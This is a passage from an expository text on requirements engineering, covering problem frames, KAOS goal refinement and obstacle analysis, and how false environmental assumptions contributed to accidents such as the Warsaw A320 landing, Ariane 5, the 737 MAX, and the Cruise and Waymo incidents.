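One of their examples is the treatment log. Without an accurate log, clinicians cannot resume an interrupted treatment without risking an overdose. The control system orders radiation in short bursts and orders a log entry for each. The beam may cut out, the disk may fail, and the network may lose messages, so the log cannot always match the dose exactly. The requirement is that the number of log entries and the number of dose units in the patient never differ by more than one. It constrains both the log and the patient, so the diagram has two branches, and the analyst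 moves the requirement along each of them:

- *Log*: it contains no more entries than the control system has requested and no fewer than it has acknowledged.
- *Patient*: the number of dose units received equals the number of bursts delivered.
- *Beam equipment*: it delivers only bursts that the control system has requested, and acknowledges only bursts that it has delivered.

In the resulting specification, the control system requests each burst and its log entry as a pair, and waits for both acknowledgements before requesting the next pair. Once it has requested 50 pairs, the equipment has acknowledged at least 49 bursts and the log at least 49 entries, so the patient has received 49 or 50 units and the log has 49 or 50 entries.

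The assumption about the patient deserves the most suspicion. If each burst delivered 1.1 units, the patient would receive 55 units from 50 bursts, but the log would show 50 and the control system would still meet its specification. Seater and colleagues' checks with the Alloy Analyzer could not detect this error, but a beam engineer who read the assumption could.

The analyst has to come up with the assumptions, or breadcrumbs, which must be both true and useful. Seater and colleagues consider this burden the method's biggest shortcoming. Seater and Jackson add that when a diagram has several branches, choices made on one can contradict choices made on another, and the designer then has to reason about the whole system again.

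### Putting the subproblems back together

Jackson did not intend a frame to fit a whole realistic problem. An analyst is supposed to split the problem into subproblems that do fit, each with its own machine, its own part of the world and its own requirement. In the 2008 keynote, he splits the lift into six:

- provide lift service according to priority rules
- let the building manager edit those rules
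- brake the car when there is a dangerous fault
- maintain a model of the lift equipment in order to detect faults
- operate the lobby display
- maintain the model that the display uses

The same domain can appear in several subproblems with a different description in each. For lift service, the analyst can assume that the car moves when the motor runs and stops when the motor stops. The braking subproblem exists because this assumption is sometimes false. If analysts put both descriptions into a single W, they could prove the safety requirement vacuously even for a lift with no brake, because the lift service description rules out dangerous faults. That description therefore needs a condition such as "while the equipment has no fault".

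Even if every subproblem has a sound argument, their machines can get in each other's way. Jackson describes several forms of this:

- *Interference*: one machine reads a model while another is changing it, and so reads a half-updated version. Programmers can prevent this by letting only one machine use the model at a time.
- *Scheduling*: in a library, the subproblem about loans treats membership as fixed, but members join and leave. Locking the data does not answer whether someone with one week of membership left may borrow a book for two weeks. The library has to decide.
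- *Conflict*: a passenger's request requires the lift car to move, while a fault requires the brake to hold it where it is.

When two requirements conflict, one has to take precedence. One way to enforce this is to put an extra machine, which Cox and colleagues' review calls a *composition controller*, between the two conflicting machines and the equipment they share. In the lift, it would pass on the service machine's commands only while the safety machine is not holding the brake. The building's owner can then no longer expect the lift to answer every request, so the service requirement needs an exception for faults. The analyst could not have seen the need for this exception by looking at lift service alone.

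Jackson recommends leaving all of this until each subproblem has its own specification, so that the analyst first sees each one in its simplest form. If the subproblems then need substantial rework, he takes that as a sign that doing everything at once would have been very difficult. That may be right, but if rework is always interpreted this way, it can never be evidence against his advice.

### How often real problems fit

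Frames are useful only if analysts can recognise them, and there is little evidence that they can. Cox and colleagues report an experiment by Phalp and Cox, who asked students and practitioners to match frames to realistic problems. The participants readily identified problems that fitted a single frame but not those that combined several, and Jackson's method of splitting problems requires analysts to recognise such combinations.

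*Deriving requirements from process models via the problem frames approach* describes a live industrial e-business project in which the problem did not always fit any of the five frames easily. Where no frame fitted, the researchers still found problem diagrams useful for describing the context of the requirements. Jeary and Phalp, however, argued that the five frames should be enough for web development. Other researchers have proposed new frames, including a set of twelve for geographic applications. A larger catalogue covers more problems but gives analysts more frames to choose from, and choosing was already the difficulty in the experiment.

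Seater and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the proton therapy centre. They never needed more than a dozen domains to diagram even very complex problems, but most of their diagrams did not quite fit an existing frame. For example, the treatment log is partly a display of what has happened to the patient and partly a device to control, since the control system may write an entry first and then deliver the burst to match it. Forcing this problem into the required behaviour frame would mean treating the log, the beam equipment and the patient as one device. An analyst might then assume that the device keeps the entries and the dose equal, which is what the control system has to achieve.

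Most published applications up to 2005 were small examples, and Cox and colleagues found little indication of how well the approach would work on large industrial projects.

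## Assigning goals to agents and searching for obstacles

Seater and colleagues had to invent an assumption at each step of their method, and relied on experts to notice the false ones. *Goal-oriented requirements engineering* gives analysts more help with both tasks. Analysts divide what people want into smaller goals until each can be assigned to one person, device or program, and then search for conditions that would prevent those goals from being met. The version described here, KAOS, comes from a 1993 paper by Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas.

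### Goals and agents

In KAOS, an *agent* is any active part of the system, such as a nurse, a sensor or a program. The idea comes from research on *composite systems*, which consist of software and the people and devices around it. In 1987, Martin Feather described agents as able to choose their behaviour. An agent responsible for a goal must choose only behaviour that ensures the goal. In 1992, Fickas and Helm used planning techniques to find sequences of events in which a proposed design would fail to meet its goals.

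Jackson's problem diagrams contain a box for the machine from the start, but designers of a composite system can leave open which jobs the software will do. Assigning the same goals to different agents produces different systems.

A set of subgoals *refines* a goal if the subgoals and W are consistent and together imply the goal. Analysts find subgoals by asking how to achieve a goal, and parent goals by asking why somebody wants it. For example, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde start with the goal that a nurse attends to a patient whose pulse leaves the safe range. No program can make a nurse do this, so they split the goal at the alarm. The subgoals are that a dangerous pulse sets off an alarm for the patient's bed and that a nurse responds to every alarm.

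Refinement stops when each remaining goal can be assigned to a single agent. A goal assigned to a person or device outside the software is an expectation. KAOS papers call a goal assigned to the software a requirement, but it corresponds to the specification S in Jackson and Zave's terms, since it refers only to what the software can monitor or control.

### The handbrake tree

Van Lamsweerde illustrates the method with the automatic handbrake, which should release when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot observe what she wants. It receives only a signal about the motor regime, or engine speed, which counts as rising when it is a certain amount above its neutral level. The designers therefore need a chain of statements to connect the two. In the tree below, each statement follows from the ones indented under it:

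- The brake releases exactly when the driver wants to start.
  - *Driver*: she presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start.
  - *Engine*: the motor regime rises exactly when she presses the accelerator.
  - The brake releases exactly when the regime rises.
    - The brake does not release unless the regime rises.
    - The brake releases whenever the regime rises.
      - *Sensor*: the signal to the controller is "up" exactly when the regime is rising.
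      - *Controller*: whenever the signal is "up", it sets its output to "off".
      - *Actuator*: the brake releases exactly when that output is "off".

All of this applies only to a stationary car with the brake on. Without that restriction, the tree would require the brake to come on whenever the car cruised at a steady speed.

The controller line is the specification, and the other four labelled lines are assumptions. The argument that the brake releases when the driver wants to start uses all five. The driver presses the accelerator, the regime rises, the signal changes to "up", the controller sets its output to "off", and the brake releases.

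The converse condition, that the brake releases only if the driver wants to start, keeps a parked car in place. It depends on the statement that the brake does not release unless the regime rises, which van Lamsweerde leaves without subgoals. Completing it requires also instructing the controller never to set its output to "off" unless the signal is "up". Each assumption is also needed in both directions. A sensor that misses a rise in the regime leaves the driver stuck, and one that reports a false rise can let the car roll away.

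Van Lamsweerde's distinction between properties, hypotheses and expectations is useful here because each calls for different treatment:

| Kind | Van Lamsweerde's example | What the designers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain property | The motor regime rises when the air conditioner starts | Find out whether it is true, but not negotiate it |
| Domain hypothesis | Nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees | Check that it fits the conditions of use, and check again when these change |
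| Expectation | The driver presses the accelerator if she wants to start | Get people to comply, for example through written procedures |

### When an agent can take on a goal

A goal is *realizable* by an agent if the agent can achieve it using only what it monitors and controls. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition, the agent must have some way of behaving whose possible histories are exactly those the goal allows, where a history is a sequence of states of the whole system.

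The word "exactly" excludes some trivial solutions. A controller that always kept the brake released would satisfy "the brake releases whenever the regime rises" without monitoring anything, but it would also rule out histories that the goal allows, such as those in which the brake stays on while the engine idles. A controller that can't monitor the regime could therefore satisfy the goal but not realize it.

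Comparing sets of histories is impractical, so Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five conditions holds:

| Condition | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The goal refers to something the agent cannot monitor | The brake controller cannot observe what the driver wants | Refer instead to something it can monitor |
| The goal constrains something the agent cannot control | The controller sets an output but does not move the brake | Constrain something it can control |
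| The goal depends on the future | A level-crossing gate should be open if no train will be in the crossing during the next few minutes | Act on an earlier sign, or weaken the goal |
| Outside conditions can make the goal impossible | A dispatcher cannot send a nearby ambulance if there isn't one | Prevent those conditions, or add an exception |
| The goal has no deadline | A request must be granted "eventually" | Add a deadline |

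The first three rows correspond to Jackson and Zave's rules for a specification, and the last two are new. An agent with no deadline can postpone a task forever without breaking the rule at any point, so no observation of its behaviour so far could show that it had failed.

The repair for something that the agent can't monitor replaces it in the goal with something that it can, and adds the statement that the two always agree. The repair for something that it can't control works in the same way. Applied to the lower part of the handbrake tree, the two repairs are:

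| Goal | Replacement | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Regime rises → brake releases | Signal "up" → brake releases | Signal "up" ↔ regime rises |
| Signal "up" → brake releases | Signal "up" → output "off" | Output "off" ↔ brake releases |

The final replacement leaves a goal that involves only the controller's input and output, so the controller can be responsible for it. Two further replacements produce the upper part of the tree, with the pressed accelerator replacing the driver's wish and the regime replacing the accelerator. The four replacements give four assumptions, none of which controller software can make true.

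Some repairs change the goal without adding an assumption. A deadline makes the goal stricter, and an exception gives up part of what people wanted. But if the designers decide to prevent a shortage of ambulances, they add an assumption that somebody will always keep one near every possible incident.

Realizability also does not guarantee reliability. The driver can realize the goal of pressing the accelerator when she wants to start, since she knows what she wants and controls her foot. She may still press it for another reason, such as to warm up the engine.

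### Negating an assumption and looking for causes

First versions of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, attribute many missing requirements to poor anticipation of what could go wrong with such over-ideal systems. *Obstacle analysis* is a procedure for finding out. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), define an obstacle O to a goal or assumption G by two conditions:

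O, W ⊢ ¬G

O and W are consistent

where ¬ means "not". The obstacle must be enough to defeat G, given what the designers know about the world, and it must be possible.

G must be left out of W during this test, since otherwise no obstacle to G could be consistent with W. The handbrake example shows why it is worth questioning assumptions separately. If W contains both the engine assumption and the fact that the engine regime rises when the air conditioner starts, it implies that the air conditioner never starts unless the driver is pressing the accelerator. The two statements would still pass a consistency check, like the hospital's two statements about the sound level.

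The analysis of the engine assumption goes as follows:

1. *Negate it.* The dangerous half of the assumption is that the regime rises only if the driver presses the accelerator. Its negation is that at some moment the regime is rising and she is not pressing the accelerator.
2. *Regress through W.* The analyst looks for a statement in W whose conclusion appears in the negation, and replaces that conclusion with its cause. W contains "if the air conditioner starts, the regime rises". The negation becomes "the air conditioner starts and the driver is not pressing the accelerator".
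3. *Check that it can happen.* A driver waiting at the kerb on a hot day, with the engine running, is an example.
4. *Judge how likely and how serious it is.* Van Lamsweerde rates this obstacle as critical and very likely on hot summer days.
5. *Resolve it*, if the judgement warrants the cost.

The analyst can repeat the second step to find more detailed causes. If W also states that a thermostat switches the air conditioner on when the cabin gets warm, the obstacle becomes a warm cabin and a foot off the accelerator, and the brake can release without anyone touching anything. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest stopping when the analyst can think of a scenario and choose a remedy. They also recommend starting from the goals at the bottom of the tree, because obstacles to a high-level goal are too vague to assess without much refinement.

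Regression can be tedious, so they provide a library of patterns that they checked once with a verification tool. In one pattern, a result can happen only after some intermediate event. If the result never happens, then either the event never happened, or it happened and the result still didn't follow. These two cases do not overlap, and they cover every possible failure. For example, when a meeting organiser asks a participant which dates suit her and gets no answer, either the request never reached her or she received it and did not reply.

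Analysts can also use informal checklists, which are quicker but guarantee nothing. For an agent that needs information, they ask whether the information could be missing, late, out of date, corrupted, or confused with information about something else. For example, the nurse who responds to alarms may confuse one bed's alarm with another's and go to the wrong bed.

### Resolving the air-conditioning problem

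Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several strategies for an obstacle. Here is how they might work for the handbrake:

| Strategy | Application | What it costs or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | Release when the regime rises and the air conditioner is off | The controller needs an accurate signal from the air conditioner |
| Choose a different subgoal | Release when the driver presses a button, or when a sensor on the accelerator shows that she is pressing it | She uses the button or pedal only when she wants to start |
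| Choose a different agent | The driver releases the brake by hand | The car loses the feature |
| Prevent the obstacle | Block the air conditioner while the brake is on and nobody is pressing the accelerator | Passengers sit in a hot car |
| Change the world | Fit an air conditioner that does not affect the engine | The car costs more |
| Make the obstacle rarer | Tell drivers to switch off the air conditioner before they get out | Some will forget |
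| Restore the goal afterwards | Reapply the brake if the car moves while nobody is pressing the accelerator | The car moves a little first, and the controller needs a sensor on the wheels |
| Do nothing | Accept that the brake will sometimes release | Only sensible if the consequences are minor |

Van Lamsweerde suggests either the weaker goal or a different subgoal that uses a button or a spoken command. With the weaker goal, the brake can stay on when the driver wants to start and the regime rises, because on a hot day the air conditioner may run for the whole journey. To avoid this, the controller would have to work out whether the air conditioner or the driver had raised the regime, which takes more information than an on/off signal.

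The weaker goal also covers only one cause. A cold engine may idle faster than a warm one, so a cold morning could release the brake as well. If two strategies cost about the same, van Lamsweerde and Letier prefer the one that resolves more obstacles. By this rule, a sensor on the accelerator is better, because the designers no longer need the engine assumption and it does not matter what else speeds up the engine.

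They would still depend on the driver assumption, which fails when she revs the engine in neutral to warm it up. A button avoids this, but on a hill it releases the brake before the engine is pulling. The regime was a reasonable choice here, since a rising regime is some evidence that the engine can hold the car. A controller could require both a pressed accelerator and a rising regime before releasing the brake. After any such change, the analyst has to search for obstacles again, because the new tree contains new assumptions.

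Most of these options are available only early in a project. Van Lamsweerde and Letier contrast their approach with *exception handling*, in which programmers write code for abnormal situations. By the time the programmers start, the boundary between the software and its environment is usually fixed. If the car has no sensor on the accelerator, a programmer who hears about the air conditioner can't add one.

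The example also makes it harder to say how much of the world an analyst should study. Van Lamsweerde reports that Jackson advises analysts to keep to the subject matter of the problem, so someone working on handbrakes can ignore damping devices. Van Lamsweerde argues that the analyst has to include the air conditioner, though it seems just as irrelevant. Jackson's advice is still needed, because a car has thousands of parts and nobody can describe them all in case one affects the brake.

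### The London Ambulance Service

The London Ambulance Service's new computer system for sending out ambulances had two major failures in October and November 1992. The researchers reconstructed the goals of such a system from the inquiry report, then applied both methods to it.

Letier and van Lamsweerde start from the goal that, within three minutes of an urgent call, an available ambulance that can reach the incident in 11 minutes is on its way. The dispatching software fails the realizability test in several ways:

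| What the software lacks | What the designers add | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the incident is | A form with details of the incident | The control assistant who takes the call |
| Control over ambulances | An order allocating an ambulance to the incident | The crew, who must set off when they receive it |
| Knowledge of where ambulances are and whether they are free | A record for each ambulance | Crews, radio operators, terminals in the ambulances and the tracking system, in various possible combinations |
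| A nearby ambulance in every case | A goal that one is always available within 11 minutes of any place | Letier and van Lamsweerde name no agent |

The software's specification is much narrower than the original goal. Once a form exists, the software must allocate an ambulance that its records show as free and near enough, if they show one. If a record lists an ambulance as free while its crew is treating a patient, the software can meet this specification without any ambulance setting off. The three minutes also have to cover taking the call, allocating the ambulance and getting the crew on the road, so a slow assistant can use up the time before the software has a form to work on.

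Van Lamsweerde and Letier then looked for obstacles to the goals at the bottom of the tree. One goal is that an ambulance sets off when its station receives a printed order. They found that the order may be for an unavailable ambulance, that the crew may ignore it, or that a crew may take a different ambulance from the one on the order. Many of the reported failures, they say, came from handling this last obstacle badly, and they list several remedies:

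- The crew tells the radio operator, who corrects the records.
- A barrier at the station keeps an ambulance in unless its terminal has received the order.
- The printed order omits the address, which appears only on the terminal in the right ambulance. This is risky if terminals often break down.
- The order leaves the choice of ambulance to the crew.

Another obstacle was that crews got lost in unfamiliar parts of the city. The original system had avoided this by sending ambulances only to incidents in their own division. The system that failed allocated them across the whole of London, and its replacement went back to allocating them by division.

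According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, the obstacles they derived covered the problems that occurred in 1992 and many that could have occurred but did not. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they took the goals from a report on the failures, and so knew what had gone wrong. They don't say how many of the additional obstacles would have been worth an engineer's time. They also thank a colleague for finding an error in one of the derivations.

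A comparison with Colin Potts, who introduced the term "obstacle" in 1995, is fairer in one respect, because it uses an example he had already analysed informally. He had found 17 obstacles for a meeting-scheduling program, and the formal techniques produced all 17 and about a dozen more. Letier and van Lamsweerde report that the realizability test let them build fairly large goal trees for the ambulance service and a railway system significantly faster than before, but they give no measurements.

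### Automatic generation and probabilities

Van Lamsweerde and Letier did not think *model checking* could replace their derivations. A model checker is a program that searches a formal model for a sequence of events that violates a given property. It needs a detailed model of how the system operates, which does not exist early in a project. It also returns a single such sequence, whereas choosing a remedy requires a general description of what went wrong.

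Later researchers dealt with the second problem by combining model checking with inductive learning. The model checker supplies sequences in which a goal fails and others in which it holds, and the learning program looks for a condition that distinguishes them. For the handbrake, the learning program might receive several sequences in which the brake releases although nobody has touched the accelerator. If the air conditioner starts in all of these sequences and in none where the goal holds, the program can propose the air conditioner starting as the obstacle. It could not find this obstacle if the model did not include the air conditioner, because none of the sequences would contain it.

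Probabilities help with the fourth step of the procedure, judging how much an obstacle matters. Under some requirements, a condition must hold only in, say, 99.9% of cases. Van Lamsweerde noted that satisfaction arguments and obstacle analysis become much more complicated for such requirements, and that analysts had little support for them. In later versions of the procedure, experts estimate how often the most detailed obstacles occur, and the analyst works up the tree to calculate how often the top goal will fail.

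Suppose that the air conditioner starts while the driver's foot is off the accelerator on 1% of the occasions when she stops with the handbrake on. Suppose too that on 0.5% of these occasions she revs the engine without wanting to leave. If the two are independent and nothing else goes wrong, the brake holds as it should on

0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 98.5%

of occasions. If the requirement is 99.9%, the shortfall is 1.4 percentage points. Removing the first obstacle reduces it to 0.4 points, while removing only the second leaves it at 0.9 points, so the air conditioner should come first if the costs are similar.

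These figures are no better than the estimates behind them, and the independence assumption can be wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier point out that in the ambulance failures, several obstacles made each other's effects worse.

### Complete relative to what is written down

For important goals, an analyst wants to know whether any obstacles are missing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles *domain-complete* for G if

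¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, W ⊢ G

That is, if none of the obstacles occurs and W is true, then G must hold.

Suppose the designers have found two obstacles to the engine assumption, the air conditioner and a cold engine. To prove that there are no others, they need a statement in W that the engine speed rises only if the driver presses the accelerator, the air conditioner starts or the engine is cold. This statement makes the set of obstacles domain-complete. But some engines also speed up when the driver turns the steering wheel of a stationary car, to make up for the load from the power steering. For a car with such an engine, the proof would be valid but the list would be missing an obstacle.

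Van Lamsweerde and Letier make the same point with an aeroplane whose wheels should turn whenever it is moving on the runway. They find three obstacles: the wheels may not be out, they may be blocked, or the aeroplane may be skimming over water. These are domain-complete only if W includes the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aeroplane is moving on the runway and none of the three occurs.

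A false statement in W can also lead analysts to identify an obstacle that does not necessarily prevent the goal from being met. In their analysis of the ambulance service, van Lamsweerde and Letier use the domain property that if a crew arrives on time, its remaining travel time to the incident has been falling steadily. From this they derive the obstacle that the ambulance stops. But a crew can wait ten seconds at a crossing and still arrive within 11 minutes.

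The method does give analysts a way to extend W, which Van Lamsweerde and Letier do not expect to be complete at the start. To find obstacles to a result, an analyst can ask experts what has to be true for it to happen, and each answer is a new domain property. The analyst can then complete the list of obstacles by adding one for the case in which the goal fails although none of the known obstacles has occurred. For the engine assumption, this is the case in which the regime rises, nobody is pressing the accelerator, the air conditioner is not starting and the engine is warm.

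The analyst can then ask a mechanic whether this ever happens, but the mechanic might not think of the steering. If the car has a sensor on the accelerator, its software could also record such cases on the road.

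## Accidents caused by false assumptions about the environment

Analysts use obstacle analysis to find false assumptions before a system goes into use, and accident investigators find them afterwards. Accident reports often record what the designers assumed as well as what the software did. They also record what else went wrong, so readers can check how often the program met its specification and a single false statement in W caused the accident.

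### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and 56 people were injured.

Jackson made the accident a standard example in requirements engineering. In Easterbrook's version, the requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by directing engine power forwards, should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and at no other time. The software cannot detect this movement directly, so the specification makes reverse thrust available exactly when sensors on the wheels send pulses. The argument that this meets the requirement assumes that the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The second assumption is false when an aircraft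 aquaplanes, or skims over water, which is the obstacle van Lamsweerde and Letier found. Van Lamsweerde suggests, more cautiously, that a wrong assumption of this kind might have caused the accident.

The logic in the official report is different. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions for two of the braking devices:

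| Device | When the software allowed it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift | The shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, or the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed |

Reverse thrust therefore depended on weight, not on the wheels turning, since it took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress each shock absorber. The assumption that an aircraft on the runway presses down this hard on both legs was false.

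The pilots had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers started to work only then. The investigators thought aquaplaning had probably begun at touchdown, which may explain why the wheel speeds did not release the spoilers sooner. The aquaplaning certainly made the later braking worse.

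The designers needed both landing gear legs to be compressed when the aircraft was on the ground, and only then. The legs were not both compressed in the air, which kept the reversers from opening in flight. But for nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground without both legs compressed.

A rough calculation suggests that those seconds mattered. When the right leg touched, the aircraft was moving at about 87 metres per second and had 2,030 metres of runway left. At the average deceleration it later achieved, about 2.1 metres per second squared, it needed

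87² ÷ (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,800 metres

to stop. With all its brakes working from the first contact, it could have stopped on the runway, though with little to spare. In fact it was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end.

Even so, the investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the pilots did not react to the cockpit instruments that showed it. They could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators said the design of the braking logic and gaps in the operating manual affected the crew's actions. They also found that the control tower had delayed wind data.

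The investigators recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers, which the crew could not release. An override would add to W the expectation that pilots know when they are on the ground. At Warsaw the pilots correctly judged that they were on the ground before the software registered it, although the investigators concluded that the pilots wrongly believed both legs had touched.

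### Ariane 5 and the trajectory of Ariane 4

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software was almost the same as that on the older Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4 the engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the crew could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. The crew used this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch in a different way and did not need the feature, but the project kept it to keep the software common to both rockets.

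The program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables that might not fit. They protected four of them and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

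The assumption that the horizontal bias would stay within range held on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the launch sequence the value became too large to fit. The specification required the inertial reference unit to report any such error, store the details and shut its processor down. The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same program on the same data. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

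The shutdown rule relied on a different assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults. If one unit breaks by chance, switching to the other makes sense. The assumption fails when both units contain the same mistake. In the reference model, this assumption belongs in M, the description of the computing platform, not in W.

The Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it", at least in making the processor stop, but it did not consider the specification correct. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, a software model replaced the real unit, so the simulations could not reveal the unit's error, as one would expect from Smith's argument about simulations. When investigators later ran the real software with the trajectory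 from the flight, it failed in the same way.

The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The Board found that the partners had agreed on this decision, but that the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. Its recommendations therefore include finding every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives from equipment.

The Board blamed the failure on "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann (1996) argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the real faults lay instead in how the project captured the requirements of the rocket and its environment, and in how it designed and sized the on-board computing system. The two accounts describe the same events. An unprotected conversion is a programming error if the program is supposed to work for any rocket, but a reasonable way to save processing if W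 limits the program to Ariane 4.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like the older models. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

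Boeing also had to show that a malfunction of MCAS would not endanger the aircraft. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. The safety argument therefore assumed that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it with the trim switches and, if it continued, cut the power to the tail's motor.

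On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed over control and the aircraft dived into the sea. MCAS was designed to act again a few seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the bad reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the pilots had to work out what was wrong while all this was happening. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

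MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and the expectation about pilots was false, but the decision to rely on one sensor was also a problem. Patcas and colleagues' test for the four-variable model shows why. If a sensor can be wrong by 21 degrees, the same high reading can come from an aircraft that needs its nose pushed down or from one that is flying normally, so no program relying on that sensor alone can respond correctly to both. The pilots had to compensate for what the software could not detect. Boeing's redesign compares the aircraft's two sensors and prevents MCAS from acting if their readings differ too much.

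The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and the assumptions about pilots, which they noted were consistent with industry guidelines. Others included a replacement sensor that a repair shop had wrongly calibrated, the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals, and the crew's poor coordination. The investigators of the Ethiopian crash blamed MCAS, while their American counterparts thought the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

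### A pedestrian under a driverless car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped on top of her. It then pulled over towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

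Cruise designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and to stay still after others. A report on the crash by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still. Cruise had recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023.

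Whether a false assumption about the world caused this accident depends on where the boundary of the machine lies. If the engineers who wrote the rule for pulling over treated the collision detector as a device they had been given, then W contained the false assumption that nobody is under the car when the detector reports a side impact. For the company as a whole, the detector is part of the machine. The specification then has to say what the machine should do after a frontal collision with a person, and the machine violated it, so the error is a software defect.

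Cruise's managers were partly responsible for the consequences the company faced. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, amid a dispute over how fully the company had told regulators about the dragging. The lawyers' 2024 report attributed the failure to inform regulators fully to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward them. This failure played no part in the collision.

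### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, in some cases blocking emergency crews and public transport (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Waymo's taxis have to cross a junction safely when its traffic lights are out, without holding up everyone else. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a member of staff to confirm before they go. To conclude that this rule keeps the road clear, we must assume that somebody will answer quickly.

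Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could deal with them. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 50 a minute, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The wait depends on how many requests the whole fleet sends, so an engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would not see it.

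The expectation had been reasonable at first, because Waymo introduced the checks early in its deployment and found that they worked during smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour told city supervisors that the cars also coped in the early stages of this blackout, but the checks overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening.

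The people who might have cleared the road were delayed by the same backlog. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the outage also affected cellular networks. A car that loses its connection cannot request help at all. Waymo's own account mentions only the backlog.

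Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". That fits the framework, but unlike the pilots of a 737, the people this expectation was about worked for the company that relied on it. Waymo could have kept the expectation true by adding staff or taking cars off the road earlier.

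Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes the cars less dependent on staff, but they will then rely on the outage information being correct. The remedy may not be enough. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car separately.

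The harm done by the stoppages is uncertain. Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company did not say how many cars had stalled.

### What kind of statement was false

Sorting the false statements by subject shows who could have checked them:

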